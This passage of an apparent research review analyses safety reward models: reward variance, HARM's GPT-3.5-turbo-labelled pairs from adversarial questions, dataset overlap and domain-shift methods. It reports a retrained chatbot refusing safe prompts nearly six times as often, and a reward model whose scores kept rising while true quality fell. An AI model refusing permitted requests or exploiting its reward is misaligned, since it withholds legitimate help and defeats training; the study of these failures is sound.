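Suppose a policy gives a safe and an unsafe answer equally often. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly, but the variances of their scores are 0.0001 and 0.16. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve the policy by a set amount is at least proportional to variance^(−1/3), so the minimum time is about 12 times as long with the first reward model. Multiplying all its scores by a constant doesn't solve the problem,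 so reward models must be put on a common scale before their variances are compared.

Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. If a policy almost never gives a safe answer, a reward model that only separates safe from unsafe will give nearly all the policy's answers the same low score, which provides little signal for training. The same reward model could be effective for a policy that gives safe answers half the time.

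The proofs cover extreme cases, in which a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a policy arbitrarily slowly and a very inaccurate one can improve it quickly if it happens to give a high score to one good answer. Accuracy still matters, because true quality tends to level off sooner with an inaccurate reward model and may then fall. A perfectly accurate reward model is also always optimal for selecting the best of several answers, which fits the strong correlation that *RewardBench 2* found for selection.

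Razin and colleagues tested the theory on UltraFeedback, the helpfulness dataset, with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. They trained five reward models on the same prompts but varied the share of prompts whose answer pairs came from the policy. The other pairs used UltraFeedback's existing answers from other models. A strong public reward model labelled all the pairs.

| Share of pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's answers (%) | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers (%) | Reward variance |
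|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7 | 76.2 | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6 | 75.4 | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0 | 75.8 | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6 | 73.2 | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0 | 63.0 | 0.630 |

Only the source of the answers changed, so this is an unusually clean test of in-domain data. The reward model trained without the policy's answers was 17.5 points less accurate on them than on answers from UltraFeedback. Training entirely on the policy's answers recovered only 7.3 of those points. The remaining difference is probably because two answers from the same small model are hard to rank.

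Training on the policy's own answers also increased reward variance. Across these five reward models and two perfectly accurate ones, variance correlated at 0.83 with the improvement in true quality after one pass through the training prompts. An average of variance and accuracy correlated more strongly, at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, partly because Razin and colleagues had deliberately given one of the perfectly accurate models a low variance.

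Switching only some of the pairs to the policy's answers gave most of the benefit. Replacing half the pairs raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 5.3 points and lowered it on UltraFeedback's by only 0.4. Replacing the last quarter raised accuracy on the policy's answers by 0.4 points but lowered it on UltraFeedback's by 10.2.

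## Building in-domain pairs from open-source models' answers

Collecting answers from the right chatbots is easy because anyone can run open-source models, but labelling the answers costs more. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-3.5-turbo to label answers for HARM, their system for testing chatbots with hostile questions. They added 20,034 of the resulting pairs to public safety data, and a reward model trained on the combined data came within about two points of Meta's Safety model on one test. It is unclear whether the added pairs contributed to that result.

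### From ratings to pairs

HARM's questions cover eight categories of risk, which Zhang and colleagues divided into 2,255 topics. GPT-3.5-turbo wrote 128,766 questions on these topics, using questions from Anthropic's public red-teaming data as examples. Zhang and colleagues then put 24,250 of the questions to six open models of about 7 billion parameters each: Alpaca, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Zephyr-7B-beta, Vicuna-7B, Beaver-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat.

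GPT-3.5-turbo rated the safety of every answer from 1 to 5. It followed a separate scoring guide for each category, received several answers to a question in random order, and had to give a reason for each rating. For questions about crime, a 5 meant that the answer recognised and rejected the illegal request and offered legal guidance, while a 1 meant seriously illegal content. Zhang and colleagues checked some ratings by hand and found them generally consistent with their own, but give no rate of agreement.

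They kept two answers as a preference pair if the ratings differed by at least 3. Suppose the question is how to get into a neighbour's locked car, and the six answers receive these invented ratings:

| Answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Explains how to force the lock | 1 |
| Warns that this is illegal, then explains how to force the lock | 2 |
| Hints at tools that might work | 3 |
| Suggests asking the neighbour, but doesn't mention the law | 4 |
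| Declines and suggests ringing the neighbour | 5 |
| Declines, explains the law and suggests ringing the neighbour | 5 |

One pair would consist of the question, the short refusal (5) as the safer answer and the warning followed by instructions (2) as the less safe one. Five of this question's 15 possible pairs qualify. Zhang and colleagues kept 20,034 pairs, or 5.5% of the 363,750 possible across all 24,250 questions. They do not say whether they kept every qualifying pair or only one per question.

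### What the cut-off keeps and discards

On a five-point scale, only three combinations of ratings differ by 3 or more: 5 and 1, 5 and 2, and 4 and 1. Every safer answer in the new data is therefore rated 4 or 5, every less safe answer is rated 1 or 2, and no answer is rated 3.

If no rating is off by more than one point, two answers whose ratings differ by 3 must have true values at least one point apart, in the same order. A difference of 2 could come from a tie, and a difference of 1 could come from the opposite order. So 3 is the smallest cut-off that guarantees correct labels under this assumption. It doesn't protect against consistent errors. For example, if GPT-3.5-turbo overrates needless refusals, many of them will be labelled the safer answer in pairs that pass the cut-off.

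The drawback is that borderline comparisons disappear. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for jokes about bisexual people. GPT-3.5-turbo scored a refusal 5, an answer with kind jokes 4, a hesitant answer with some popular jokes 3, and an answer with stereotyping jokes 2. Only the refusal and the stereotyping jokes form a pair, so the reward model learns nothing from this example about how kind jokes compare with either of them.

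The same thing can happen at the unsafe end of the scale. When asked how to hide an affair with a partner's sister, Alpaca gave tips straight away, while Mistral and Zephyr first disapproved and then gave longer lists of tips. If all three answers were rated 1 or 2, no comparison among them would enter the training data. Yet a reward model scoring a chatbot's replies in a hostile conversation often has to judge this kind of difference. The reward model also learns little from the obvious pairs once it ranks them correctly with confidence.

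The cut-off may also have changed the mix of topics. Converted back to the five-point scale, the average ratings of the least safe and safest of the six models were as follows:

| Category | Least safe model | Safest model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime and illegality | 2.5 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Unethical behaviour | 2.7 | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Privacy | 2.8 | 4.4 | 1.7 |
| Harm and safety | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
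| Misinformation | 3.7 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| High-stakes professional advice | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Bias and fairness | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.5 |
| Environmental and social ethics | 3.6 | 4.1 | 0.4 |

Individual answers vary more than these averages, but differences of 3 were probably much more common for crime than for medical or legal advice. Zhang and colleagues spread their questions evenly over topics, but the cut-off may have made the pairs less evenly spread. They don't report how many pairs came from each category.

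The averages also suggest that Llama-2-7B-Chat supplied many of the safer answers and Alpaca many of the less safe ones, so the reward model could have learned to recognise which chatbot wrote an answer.

### The full mixture

The new pairs made up less than a fifth of the training data:

| Source | Pairs | Share | Format | Who labelled the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51,166 | 45.0% | Single questions | Mainly people |
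| Anthropic Harmless | 42,393 | 37.3% | Conversations | People |
| New pairs | 20,034 | 17.6% | Single questions | GPT-3.5-turbo |
| Total | 113,593 | | | |

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on this mixture with the usual pairwise loss. They call the new pairs in-domain, which is accurate for the first question of a HARM conversation because the questions and the chatbots are the same. But the reward model also scored four further rounds, in which another language model kept pressing the chatbot. That model was trained on Anthropic's records of people doing the same, so the Anthropic conversations may have been the closer match for those rounds.

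The PKU-SafeRLHF figure covers only pairs with one answer labelled safe and the other unsafe. These make up at most 17% of the more than 300,000 pairs in the version that Zhang and colleagues used. Adding pairs with two safe or two unsafe answers had lowered accuracy on their own test set. In the excluded pairs they read, they found relatively little difference in safety between the answers, and they suggested that such pairs might add noise to the training.

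*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which Zhang and colleagues cite as the source of the data, reports figures that support that explanation. Annotators agreed on 81.68% of the safe or unsafe labels, but on only 60.91% of the harmlessness rankings, where chance would give 50%. They saw the safety labels before ranking the answers, and the rules required them to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, so they should have agreed on nearly all pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. If those pairs made up 17% of the comparisons and agreement on them was perfect, agreement on the rest was about 53%.

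Such pairs are also hard for reward models. Ji and colleagues trained one on a smaller version of BeaverTails to score harm, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. The model classified 95.62% of test answers correctly but ranked only 74.37% of pairs correctly, so most of the pairs it misranked probably contained two safe or two unsafe answers.

Still, pairs that are hard to rank can be useful training data. Zhang and colleagues do not publish figures from their own test set or describe its contents. If it consisted of clear cases, a reward model trained on clear cases would have had an advantage, and any loss of accuracy on close calls would have gone unnoticed.

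The BeaverTails annotation guide told annotators to rank an answer with advice, facts or legal background above a bare refusal, even when both are safe. Only pairs of two safe answers can record that preference, and those pairs were discarded. The cut-off also removed comparisons between ratings of 5 and 4, so little in the PKU-SafeRLHF or GPT-3.5-turbo data teaches the reward model that a careful answer is better than a curt refusal.

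Some evidence suggests that finer rankings help when the score is used to train a chatbot. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca-7B with their harm-scoring model, which had learned from rankings of all kinds and from safety labels. GPT-4 judged the result more harmless than the original Alpaca in 82.57% of comparisons. When they used a set of 14 safe-or-unsafe classifiers instead, the figure was 64.50% at best. The two systems differed in more than the use of rankings, so this is only weak evidence that Zhang and colleagues may have discarded useful information.

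### What the result on Anthropic Harmless can show

The finished reward model ranked 72.5% of the Anthropic Harmless test pairs correctly, against 74.7% for Meta's Safety model. Zhang and colleagues call the two results comparable and point out that Meta had about a million comparisons of its own. Their mixture had only 113,593 pairs, most of them free to download.

The comparison is less impressive given the test set. Both reward models had trained on Anthropic Harmless, the data that mattered most for this test. Meta collected its own comparisons to score Llama 2's answers, so there was no particular reason for them to help much on Anthropic's older conversations.

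Other researchers have trained reward models on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs alone, and their results give a rough idea of what HARM's reward model might have scored without the new pairs. Le and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B version scored 72.54%. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* covers six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, the weakest of which scored 70.3%. Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did the same with three sizes of Google's PaLM 2, and all scored at least 72.5%.

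| Reward model | Starting model | Training pairs | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Mixture of three sources | 72.5 |
| Le and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Anthropic Harmless only | 72.5 |
| *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* | GPT-2 and SmolLM2, six sizes | Anthropic Harmless only | 70.3–73.8 |
| Sidahmed and colleagues | PaLM 2, three sizes | Anthropic Harmless only | 72.5–79.1 |

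The starting models and test splits differ, and the small models' accuracy is slightly inflated because their best checkpoints were chosen using the same data that measured it. These results therefore can't establish how Llama-2-7B would score if trained on Anthropic Harmless alone. But they make it quite possible that it would also have scored about 72.5%, in which case neither the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs nor the new ones made any difference on this test.

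Accuracy in the seventies seems to require suitable training data. *RewardBench* (2024) lists three general reward models that scored between 67% and 72% on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs but only 51% to 54% on the harmlessness pairs. So HARM's result probably shows the value of the in-domain part of its training data, which is Anthropic's own pairs.

Anthropic Harmless is the wrong test set for judging the 20,034 new pairs. Zhang and colleagues added these pairs to cover HARM's questions and the six chatbots' answers, whereas Anthropic Harmless has different questions, older chatbots and human labels. The new pairs could have raised accuracy on HARM's questions by ten points without changing the 72.5%, or they could have had no effect. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy on HARM's questions or results for a version trained without the new pairs.

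The gain may be modest in some categories and larger in others. According to the BeaverTails paper, its questions come mainly from the same Anthropic red-teaming data that supplied HARM's examples, and Alpaca-7B wrote the answers. The PKU-SafeRLHF pairs may therefore have already been close to HARM's domain on requests for criminal help.

The labelling rules differ more for false information. Under the BeaverTails guide, a false statement is unsafe only if it concerns personal safety, law or morality. For example, annotators were to label as safe a statement that gave 6 January 2021 as the date of a Ukrainian presidential election. HARM has one category for falsehoods and conspiracy theories and another for overconfident professional advice. The new pairs in these categories could have taught the reward model a rule it would not have learned from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, but the cut-off probably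 left few of them.

### The reward model as a judge of Zephyr

Zhang and colleagues also used the reward model to check whether they had made a chatbot safer. For the 3,808 questions on which Zephyr-7B-beta's answer had been rated below 3, they had GPT-3.5-turbo write better answers, instructing it to refuse risky requests clearly and offer safety guidance. They added the resulting pairs of old and new answers to about 62,000 general pairs and retrained Zephyr with DPO, without using the reward model in training.

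They then gave both versions of Zephyr the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench and 1,000 questions from BeaverTails, and the reward model scored the answers:

| Test | Original Zephyr, average score | Retrained Zephyr, average score | Retrained answer scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | −3.4 | 11.1 | 89.8% |
| BeaverTails | 3.0 | 9.2 | 80.5% |

(The published win rates for AdvBench add up to 101%. The retrained model's 89.81% is exactly 467 of 520 prompts, which leaves 10.19% for the original, so the printed 11.19% looks like a misprint.)

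The retrained model is probably safer on these tests, since Zhang and colleagues trained it to refuse and AdvBench consists of requests that a chatbot should refuse. The size of the gain is harder to trust, because GPT-3.5-turbo's output was used to train both Zephyr and the reward model that scored it. Zephyr learned to imitate GPT-3.5-turbo's answers, and the reward model was trained partly on new pairs produced from GPT-3.5-turbo's ratings. If GPT-3.5-turbo overrates some kind of answer, such as a long refusal that lectures the user, both models could have learned the same bias, and the reward model would then score Zephyr too highly. Human judges, or a safety classifier trained on different data, would have been a better check.

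Some of the gain may also reflect a greater readiness to refuse. Zhang and colleagues tested this with XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about ripping the head off a cooked shrimp. The original Zephyr refused 7 of them (2.8%) and the retrained version refused 40 (16.0%). Zhang and colleagues note that GPT-4 refused 13.2% and Llama-2-70B-Chat 26.8%. They state in their introduction that the retraining does not lead to exaggerated safety, although refusals of these safe prompts rose nearly sixfold.

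The reward model was poorly suited to detecting this because all of its training data concerned safety, with no separate helpfulness comparisons. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* found that models trained only on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs scored the proper answer above a refusal on 5.76% of XSTest's safe prompts. HARM's reward model is larger and was trained on more varied data, so it may do better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it on such pairs.

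### How far BeaverTails overlaps with the training data

Zhang and colleagues present AdvBench and BeaverTails as out-of-domain tests. This is doubtful for BeaverTails, because the reward model's largest training source, PKU-SafeRLHF, comes from the same research group as BeaverTails and shares some of its questions. *Granite Guardian* (2024), a paper on IBM's safety classifiers, describes a human-labelled part of PKU-SafeRLHF as including BeaverTails prompts.

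The extent of the overlap depends on the release. In the later one, which Ji and colleagues described in 2024, language models wrote at least 77.6% of the 44,600 prompts, so at most about 10,000 could have come straight from BeaverTails. But Zhang and colleagues used a release with more than 300,000 comparisons, so it can't be the later one, which has only 166,800. Their version is much closer in size to BeaverTails itself, which has 361,903 comparisons on 16,851 distinct questions, and they cite the BeaverTails paper for both datasets. The reward model may well have seen many of the 1,000 test questions in training, but no one has published a count.

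Having seen the BeaverTails questions earlier would make the reward model's scores more reliable there than on new questions, so the test is weak evidence of how well the reward model generalises. It would not by itself favour the retrained Zephyr, whose answers were new to the reward model. BeaverTails is not far from Zephyr's retraining data either, because HARM's questions also grew out of Anthropic's red-teaming collection. AdvBench has no such known link, and the gain there was larger, so overlap is unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

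### An experiment that would isolate the new pairs

Training one more reward model, on the 93,559 public pairs alone, would show whether the new pairs helped at all. It would not show why, because the full mixture is also larger and contains a different kind of label. Four versions, all starting from Llama-2-7B with the same settings, would separate these explanations:

| Version | Public pairs | Added pairs | Total |
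|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 93,559 | none | 93,559 |
| New pairs swapped in | 73,525 | 20,034 from HARM | 93,559 |
| Other rated pairs swapped in | 73,525 | 20,034 from elsewhere | 93,559 |
| Original mixture | 93,559 | 20,034 from HARM | 113,593 |

The "other rated pairs" would come from different questions and chatbots, but GPT-3.5-turbo would rate them with the same kind of guide and the same cut-off of 3. Comparing this version with the HARM pairs would isolate the effect of relevance, since dataset size and labelling method would be the same.

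All four need testing on HARM's own questions. The more than 104,000 that Zhang and colleagues left unused could supply the test, but whole topics should be held out so that near-copies of the training questions don't inflate the results. People should label the test pairs, because if GPT-3.5-turbo labelled them, a reward model would get credit for copying its mistakes. The test should include close calls as well as clear ones, later rounds of conversation, and safe questions on which one answer refuses needlessly.

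The test set need not be very large. If two reward models disagree on 15% of 1,500 test pairs, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy is about one percentage point, so a three-point gain would be distinguishable from noise if it also held up across repeated training runs. If the HARM pairs raised accuracy and the pairs from elsewhere did not, relevance would be the likely reason. If both helped equally, the gain would come from how GPT-3.5-turbo labelled the pairs, and a developer could get it with almost any set of hostile questions.

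## Other ways to close the gap, with and without target labels

No published test measures the effect of HARM's added pairs. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) does compare training with and without AI-generated target data. It evaluates trained chatbots instead of reward models, but its safety test stays within PKU-SafeRLHF and changes only the type of harm.

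### From cybercrime to violence

Karouzos and colleagues trained two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which had no chat training. The source data was 12,300 labelled pairs about cybercrime, and the target data was 6,800 examples about violence and physical harm, without their preference labels. Most versions received supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training.

They compared five methods for the second stage. DPO and ORPO learn directly from preference pairs, and KTO learns from single answers marked desirable or undesirable. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that use a separate reward model.

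Karouzos and colleagues made synthetic target pairs by having a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write three answers to each violence prompt. They instructed it to decline anything harmful, suggest safe alternatives and still be informative. They paired each new answer with the dataset's original answer and labelled the new one as preferred without comparing the two, so an original answer that was already a good refusal still counted as worse. In spot checks on two other tasks, a judge model preferred the larger model's answer in 96.5% and 97.5% of pairs. They report no such check for safety.

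The table shows the share of answers to violence prompts that OpenAI's moderation system did not flag, in percent.

| Method and model | Before training | Cybercrime pairs only | Synthetic violence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTO, Llama | 32.9 | 35.5 | 95.5 |
| KTO, OLMo | 48.2 | 61.6 | 95.8 |
| GRPO, Llama | 32.9 | 39.5 | 95.6 |
| GRPO, OLMo | 48.2 | 46.6 | 96.0 |
| ORPO, OLMo | 48.2 | 41.9 | 96.3 |
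| DPO, OLMo | 48.2 | 58.1 | 63.1 |

The 58.1% for DPO comes from a version without the supervised stage. On Llama, every method except PPO scored above 95% with synthetic pairs.

PPO seems to have left OLMo close to where it started. After training with synthetic pairs, OLMo scored 12.35 points higher on violence than on cybercrime, almost the same difference as before any training (12.28). This is odd because supervised training on the synthetic answers alone had brought OLMo to 95.6% on violence. Either PPO undid the effect of that training or something went wrong in the setup, so the result is weak evidence about the value of target data.

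The gains also depend on the baseline. Llama trained with KTO on cybercrime data alone, without the supervised stage, scored 70.5% on violence, twice its score with that stage. Synthetic target data added 25 points to this higher baseline, compared with 60 points to the lower one. For OLMo, the corresponding gains were 19 and 34 points.

Karouzos and colleagues also tried using PKU-SafeRLHF's own violence answers in the supervised stage, followed by preference training on cybercrime. With KTO, Llama reached 60.9% using these answers alone and 64.1% using a mixture of both domains. Both scores are well above 35.5% but below the 70.5% it reached without the supervised stage. With GRPO, the violence answers lowered OLMo's score by 3 to 4 points. Many of the dataset's answers are harmful, so a model trained to imitate them without safety labels may learn to comply with harmful requests.

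### How much of the gain comes from the larger model

The synthetic versions changed both training stages, but nearly all of the improvement came from the supervised stage. OLMo scored 95.6% after supervised training on the larger model's answers. Preference training then added between 0.1 and 0.7 points with KTO, GRPO and ORPO, while DPO cut the score by more than 32 points. The reward model used for GRPO therefore had little room to raise the score, and we can't tell from the 96.0% GRPO result how accurate that reward model was.

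The larger model's skill is a second confound. Karouzos and colleagues separated its effect from that of the domain only for summarisation, by having the same larger model summarise the source Reddit posts as well as the target news articles. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which a judge model preferred Llama's news summaries to human-written ones.

| Training data | Supervised stage only | With DPO |
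|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 36.1 | 58.1 |
| Larger model's Reddit summaries | 44.2 | 62.9 |
| Larger model's news summaries | 83.4 | 78.5 |

Better-written Reddit summaries raised the win rate by 8 points in the supervised version and 5 with DPO. Switching to news added 39 and 16 points, so the domain accounts for roughly four fifths of the total gain. The amount of data doesn't explain the gain from switching, since the win rates were 83.7% (supervised) and 77.1% (DPO) with only a tenth of the synthetic news data.

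The split could be very different for safety. News summaries follow conventions that a model can't pick up from Reddit, whereas a refusal looks much the same whatever the crime. The models trained on synthetic violence answers did even better on cybercrime, where most scored above 99%. Synthetic cybercrime answers might therefore have worked nearly as well on violence. Karouzos and colleagues did not test this, so their safety results don't show that the added data had to come from the target domain.

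The safety score is also generous. Answers stopped at 128 tokens, so an answer that begins with a warning could be cut off before it becomes harmful. The score doesn't penalise needless refusals either.

A judge can understate the gap between domains if its instructions leave out the target domain's standards. In a third test, Llama was trained on an engineering forum and tested on questions from a cooking forum. With an ordinary helpfulness judge, synthetic cooking data raised the DPO win rate from 61.5% to 75.5%. When the judge was also told to look for the language of a professional cook, the win rate rose from 57.6% to 79.0%, a gain of about 21 points instead of 14.

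Synthetic answers made the models' output more uniform. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each news article and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where identical summaries score zero. After supervised training, diversity was 0.46 with Reddit data and 0.07 with synthetic news data. About 10% of the synthetic-trained summaries followed a template beginning "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones. The larger model used that template at about the same rate, so the smaller model had learned it from the larger one.

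They didn't measure diversity for safety, where shared habits like this could become a shortcut for a reward model.

### Answers from one model or from several

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, tested whether it matters which models write the answers in safety pairs. They gave six models of 7 or 8 billion parameters the same supervised training, then trained each with DPO on 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The prompts stayed the same, but the answers came from different places:

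- Own answers: the model in training wrote several answers, and a reward model picked the best and worst.
- Six-model pool: all six small models wrote answers, and the reward model picked from the whole pool.
- Eleven-model pool: the pool also included GPT-4o and four larger open models.
- GPT-4o against own: GPT-4o's answer was always preferred, and the answer from the model in training was always rejected.

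The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench led to an answer that GPT-4o rated most harmful on a five-point scale, so lower numbers are safer.

| Model in training | Own answers | Six-model pool | Eleven-model pool | GPT-4o against own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10 | 39 | 25 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 26 | 30 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 30 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3 | 17 | 5 | 52 |
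| Qwen2-7B | 27 | 45 | 30 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29 | 40 | 39 | 66 |
| Average | 14 | 28 | 22 | 54 |

A model's own answers gave the safest result in all six cases. PKU-SafeRLHF's original human-labelled pairs averaged 26. With only 100 requests, small differences such as 27 against 30 could be due to chance, but the ordering is consistent. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

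A second measure, which counts an answer as harmful if it contains no standard refusal phrase, complicates this picture. By that measure, training on the eleven-model pool was safer than training on a model's own answers for five of the six models and tied for the sixth. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, the harmful rate was 12% with the pool and 68% with its own answers. The pool probably taught the models to refuse in stock phrases, while models trained on their own answers avoided harm without using those phrases. GPT-4o's ratings are probably the better guide, since an answer can be harmless without a stock refusal.

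Wang and colleagues blame the poor results on pairs that are too easy to tell apart. They trained a linear classifier to separate preferred answers from rejected ones. It separated GPT-4o's answers from a small model's almost perfectly, but preferred and rejected answers from the same model overlapped. During DPO training on the GPT-4o pairs, the loss fell almost to zero within a few steps. The model could meet the training objective by favouring GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes an answer safe.

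Across all the models and datasets, safety was best when the classifier found the pairs moderately hard to separate. Wang and colleagues suggest that the hardest sets did worse because the two answers in each pair differed too little in safety or had inconsistent labels.

They could not identify the feature that made the answers easy to tell apart. They tested three candidates on pairs that set the dataset's human-preferred answer against the model's own, where the attack success rate was 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of the two answers, 60% after removing formatting marks, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. The explanation therefore rests on a correlation between separability and safety.

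Another possible explanation is that DPO on a model's own answers changes the probability of text it is likely to write, whereas making GPT-4o's sentences more probable may do little to stop a small model from complying in its own words.

Both explanations fit one of Karouzos and colleagues' results. Their synthetic pairs also set a stronger model's answer against a weaker one, and DPO on these pairs lowered OLMo's safety score from 95.6% to 63.1%, though Llama stayed above 95% after the same training. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Karouzos and colleagues first trained their models to imitate the stronger model before starting DPO.

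Wang and colleagues call the problem specific to safety because the source of the answers made almost no difference to scores on general benchmarks. Every version of Llama-3.1-8B averaged between 56% and 58%. But those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, which 10,000 preference pairs would hardly change, whatever the source of the answers.

HARM's pool could give a similar clue, because each chatbot answered each question once and every pair therefore compares two different chatbots' styles.

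Pooling answers from several chatbots still has advantages for a reward model that will score many chatbots. Wang and colleagues trained chatbots with DPO and did not test separate reward models, so their results don't show that HARM's pool was a mistake. A developer could keep the variety by sampling several answers from each chatbot and pairing only answers from the same one, so that authorship gives no clue to which answer is preferred. But a chatbot that nearly always refuses, or nearly always complies, would supply few usable pairs.

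### Changing only the prompts

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, changed the prompts while keeping the answering model and the labeller the same. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model wrote several answers to each prompt. The researchers treated the scores of a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and a random other answer became the rejected one. One training set used real user prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and the other used AI-generated prompts.

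They trained the model on each set with DPO. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored higher after DPO than before.

| Training prompts | New LMSYS prompts | AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| AI-generated | 67.3 | 73.3 |

Training on in-domain prompts gained 3.2 points on new LMSYS prompts and lost 1.7 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark unfamiliar to both versions, though the loss is within the margin of error. Both differences are small compared with those between sources of answers in *More is Less*, but Sun and colleagues measured general quality, not safety. The results agree with the translation experiment described earlier, where unfamiliar prompts hurt a reward model less than unfamiliar answers did.

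The same study shows that in-domain pairs don't guarantee a reward model good enough to train against. Sun and colleagues used the LMSYS pairs, built from 120,000 prompts and the policy's own answers, to train a new 8-billion-parameter reward model. When the policy wrote fresh answers during training and the new reward model scored them, the win rate reached only 57.3%. Scoring them with the 340-billion-parameter model instead gave 78.6%, and DPO on the original pairs gave 70.5%. The new reward model's scores kept rising while the true scores fell, so in-domain training did not prevent overoptimisation.

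### Aligning the two domains without labels

A developer often has plenty of prompts and answers from the target but no labels for them. Domain-invariant training uses this unlabelled text. The reward model learns from source pairs as usual, while a second term in the loss penalises differences between its internal representations of source and target answers. DIAL, a method from 2025, applies this idea to reward models. Its training objective has the form

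source preference loss + w × distance between source and target representations

where w sets the strength of the penalty. If a feature appears only in the source, such as one chatbot's favourite opening, the penalty discourages the reward model from representing it. Features that occur in both domains, such as step-by-step instructions for a crime, can survive.

In the error bound by Ben-David and colleagues, this reduces the distance term but does nothing to resolve a conflict between labelling rules.

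Matching the domains too closely can also cause errors. Suppose half of the source answers are unsafe but only 10% of the target answers are. If the source and target representations matched perfectly, any cut-off on the score would flag the same share of answers in both domains, so the two error rates would add up to at least 40 percentage points. For example, a cut-off that flagged 50% of answers would be wrong on at least 40% of target answers. The penalty could also match the wrong groups, for example by treating target answers that warn and then comply like source answers that warn and then refuse.

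### Keeping the reward model close to its starting point

Representation anchoring, which Le and colleagues proposed, needs nothing from the target at all. It assumes that a pretrained language model already has features that are useful for judging answers in many domains, and that training on one dataset can damage them. During training, a frozen copy of the original model processes the same answers, and the loss penalises the reward model for moving away from it:

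loss = preference loss + w × (D(first answer) + D(second answer))

D(answer) = Σ ‖h − h₀‖² / (T × d)

Here h is the reward model's internal vector for one token of the answer, and h₀ is the frozen copy's vector for the same token. The sum covers the answer's T tokens, and d is the number of entries in each vector. If every entry moves by 0.1, D is 0.01. Doubling the movement to 0.2 quadruples D to 0.04, so large adjustments are penalised disproportionately. The main version applies the penalty to the last layer, where the reward model computes its score. Developers can discard the frozen copy after training.

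Le and colleagues tested anchoring on reward models trained on a smaller model's labels. One measure was the larger model's lead in accuracy over the smaller one. After training on UltraFeedback, anchoring raised this lead from 0.60 to 4.41 points on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. For HelpSteer3, it raised a similar measure only from 5.79 to 6.01.

Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other training methods. The comparisons are not independent, because 24 measure the lead on an unfamiliar dataset and another 24 measure the same lead minus any loss on the familiar one. When there is no loss, the two measures are identical.

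Anchoring also failed in some cases. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchoring did 4.69 points better than its smaller teacher on UltraFeedback but 2.61 points worse on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. The penalty can only preserve what the original model had learned, so it won't help if the target depends on a distinction the model never learned. Le and colleagues didn't combine anchoring with the datasets' original labels in their main experiments. Anchoring may be more useful against errors in a smaller model's labels than against a change of domain, since most of the average loss from changing datasets remained.

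### Writing out the judgement

The third approach changes the reward model's output. Generative reward models, which several research groups developed in 2024, keep the language model's final layer and write a verdict on the two answers, often after some reasoning. In the locked-car example, the model might write that one answer explains how to force the lock while the other suggests ringing the neighbour, then name the second as safer. A probability of 0.9 for that verdict corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, in the Bradley–Terry model.

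Developers can train a reward model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict by sampling several pieces of reasoning for each source pair and rewarding those that reach the correct verdict. Reasoning about harm may carry over to new kinds of prompts better than a score that could depend on style. Developers can also put the target's labelling rules in the prompt. The main drawback is speed, because the model writes a passage of text where an ordinary reward model computes one number.

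Results for SEAM, a related method in Le and colleagues' comparison, suggest that written reasoning can help on new data while hurting on familiar data. SEAM has a large pretrained model write reasons based on stated principles, and a smaller model then chooses the label. The final reward model still outputs a score. After training on HelpSteer3, a Llama model using SEAM was 9.95 points more accurate than its smaller teacher on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs and 6.25 points more accurate on UltraFeedback, but 15.67 points less accurate on HelpSteer3 itself. General principles may miss a dataset's particular labelling habits, which would reduce accuracy on data that shares those habits but help on data that doesn't.

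## How volume, breadth and label quality compare with relevance

Besides relevant pairs, a labelling budget can pay for more pairs, a wider range of pairs or more careful labels, and each of these three has improved reward models in some experiments.

### Volume and breadth in Llama 2

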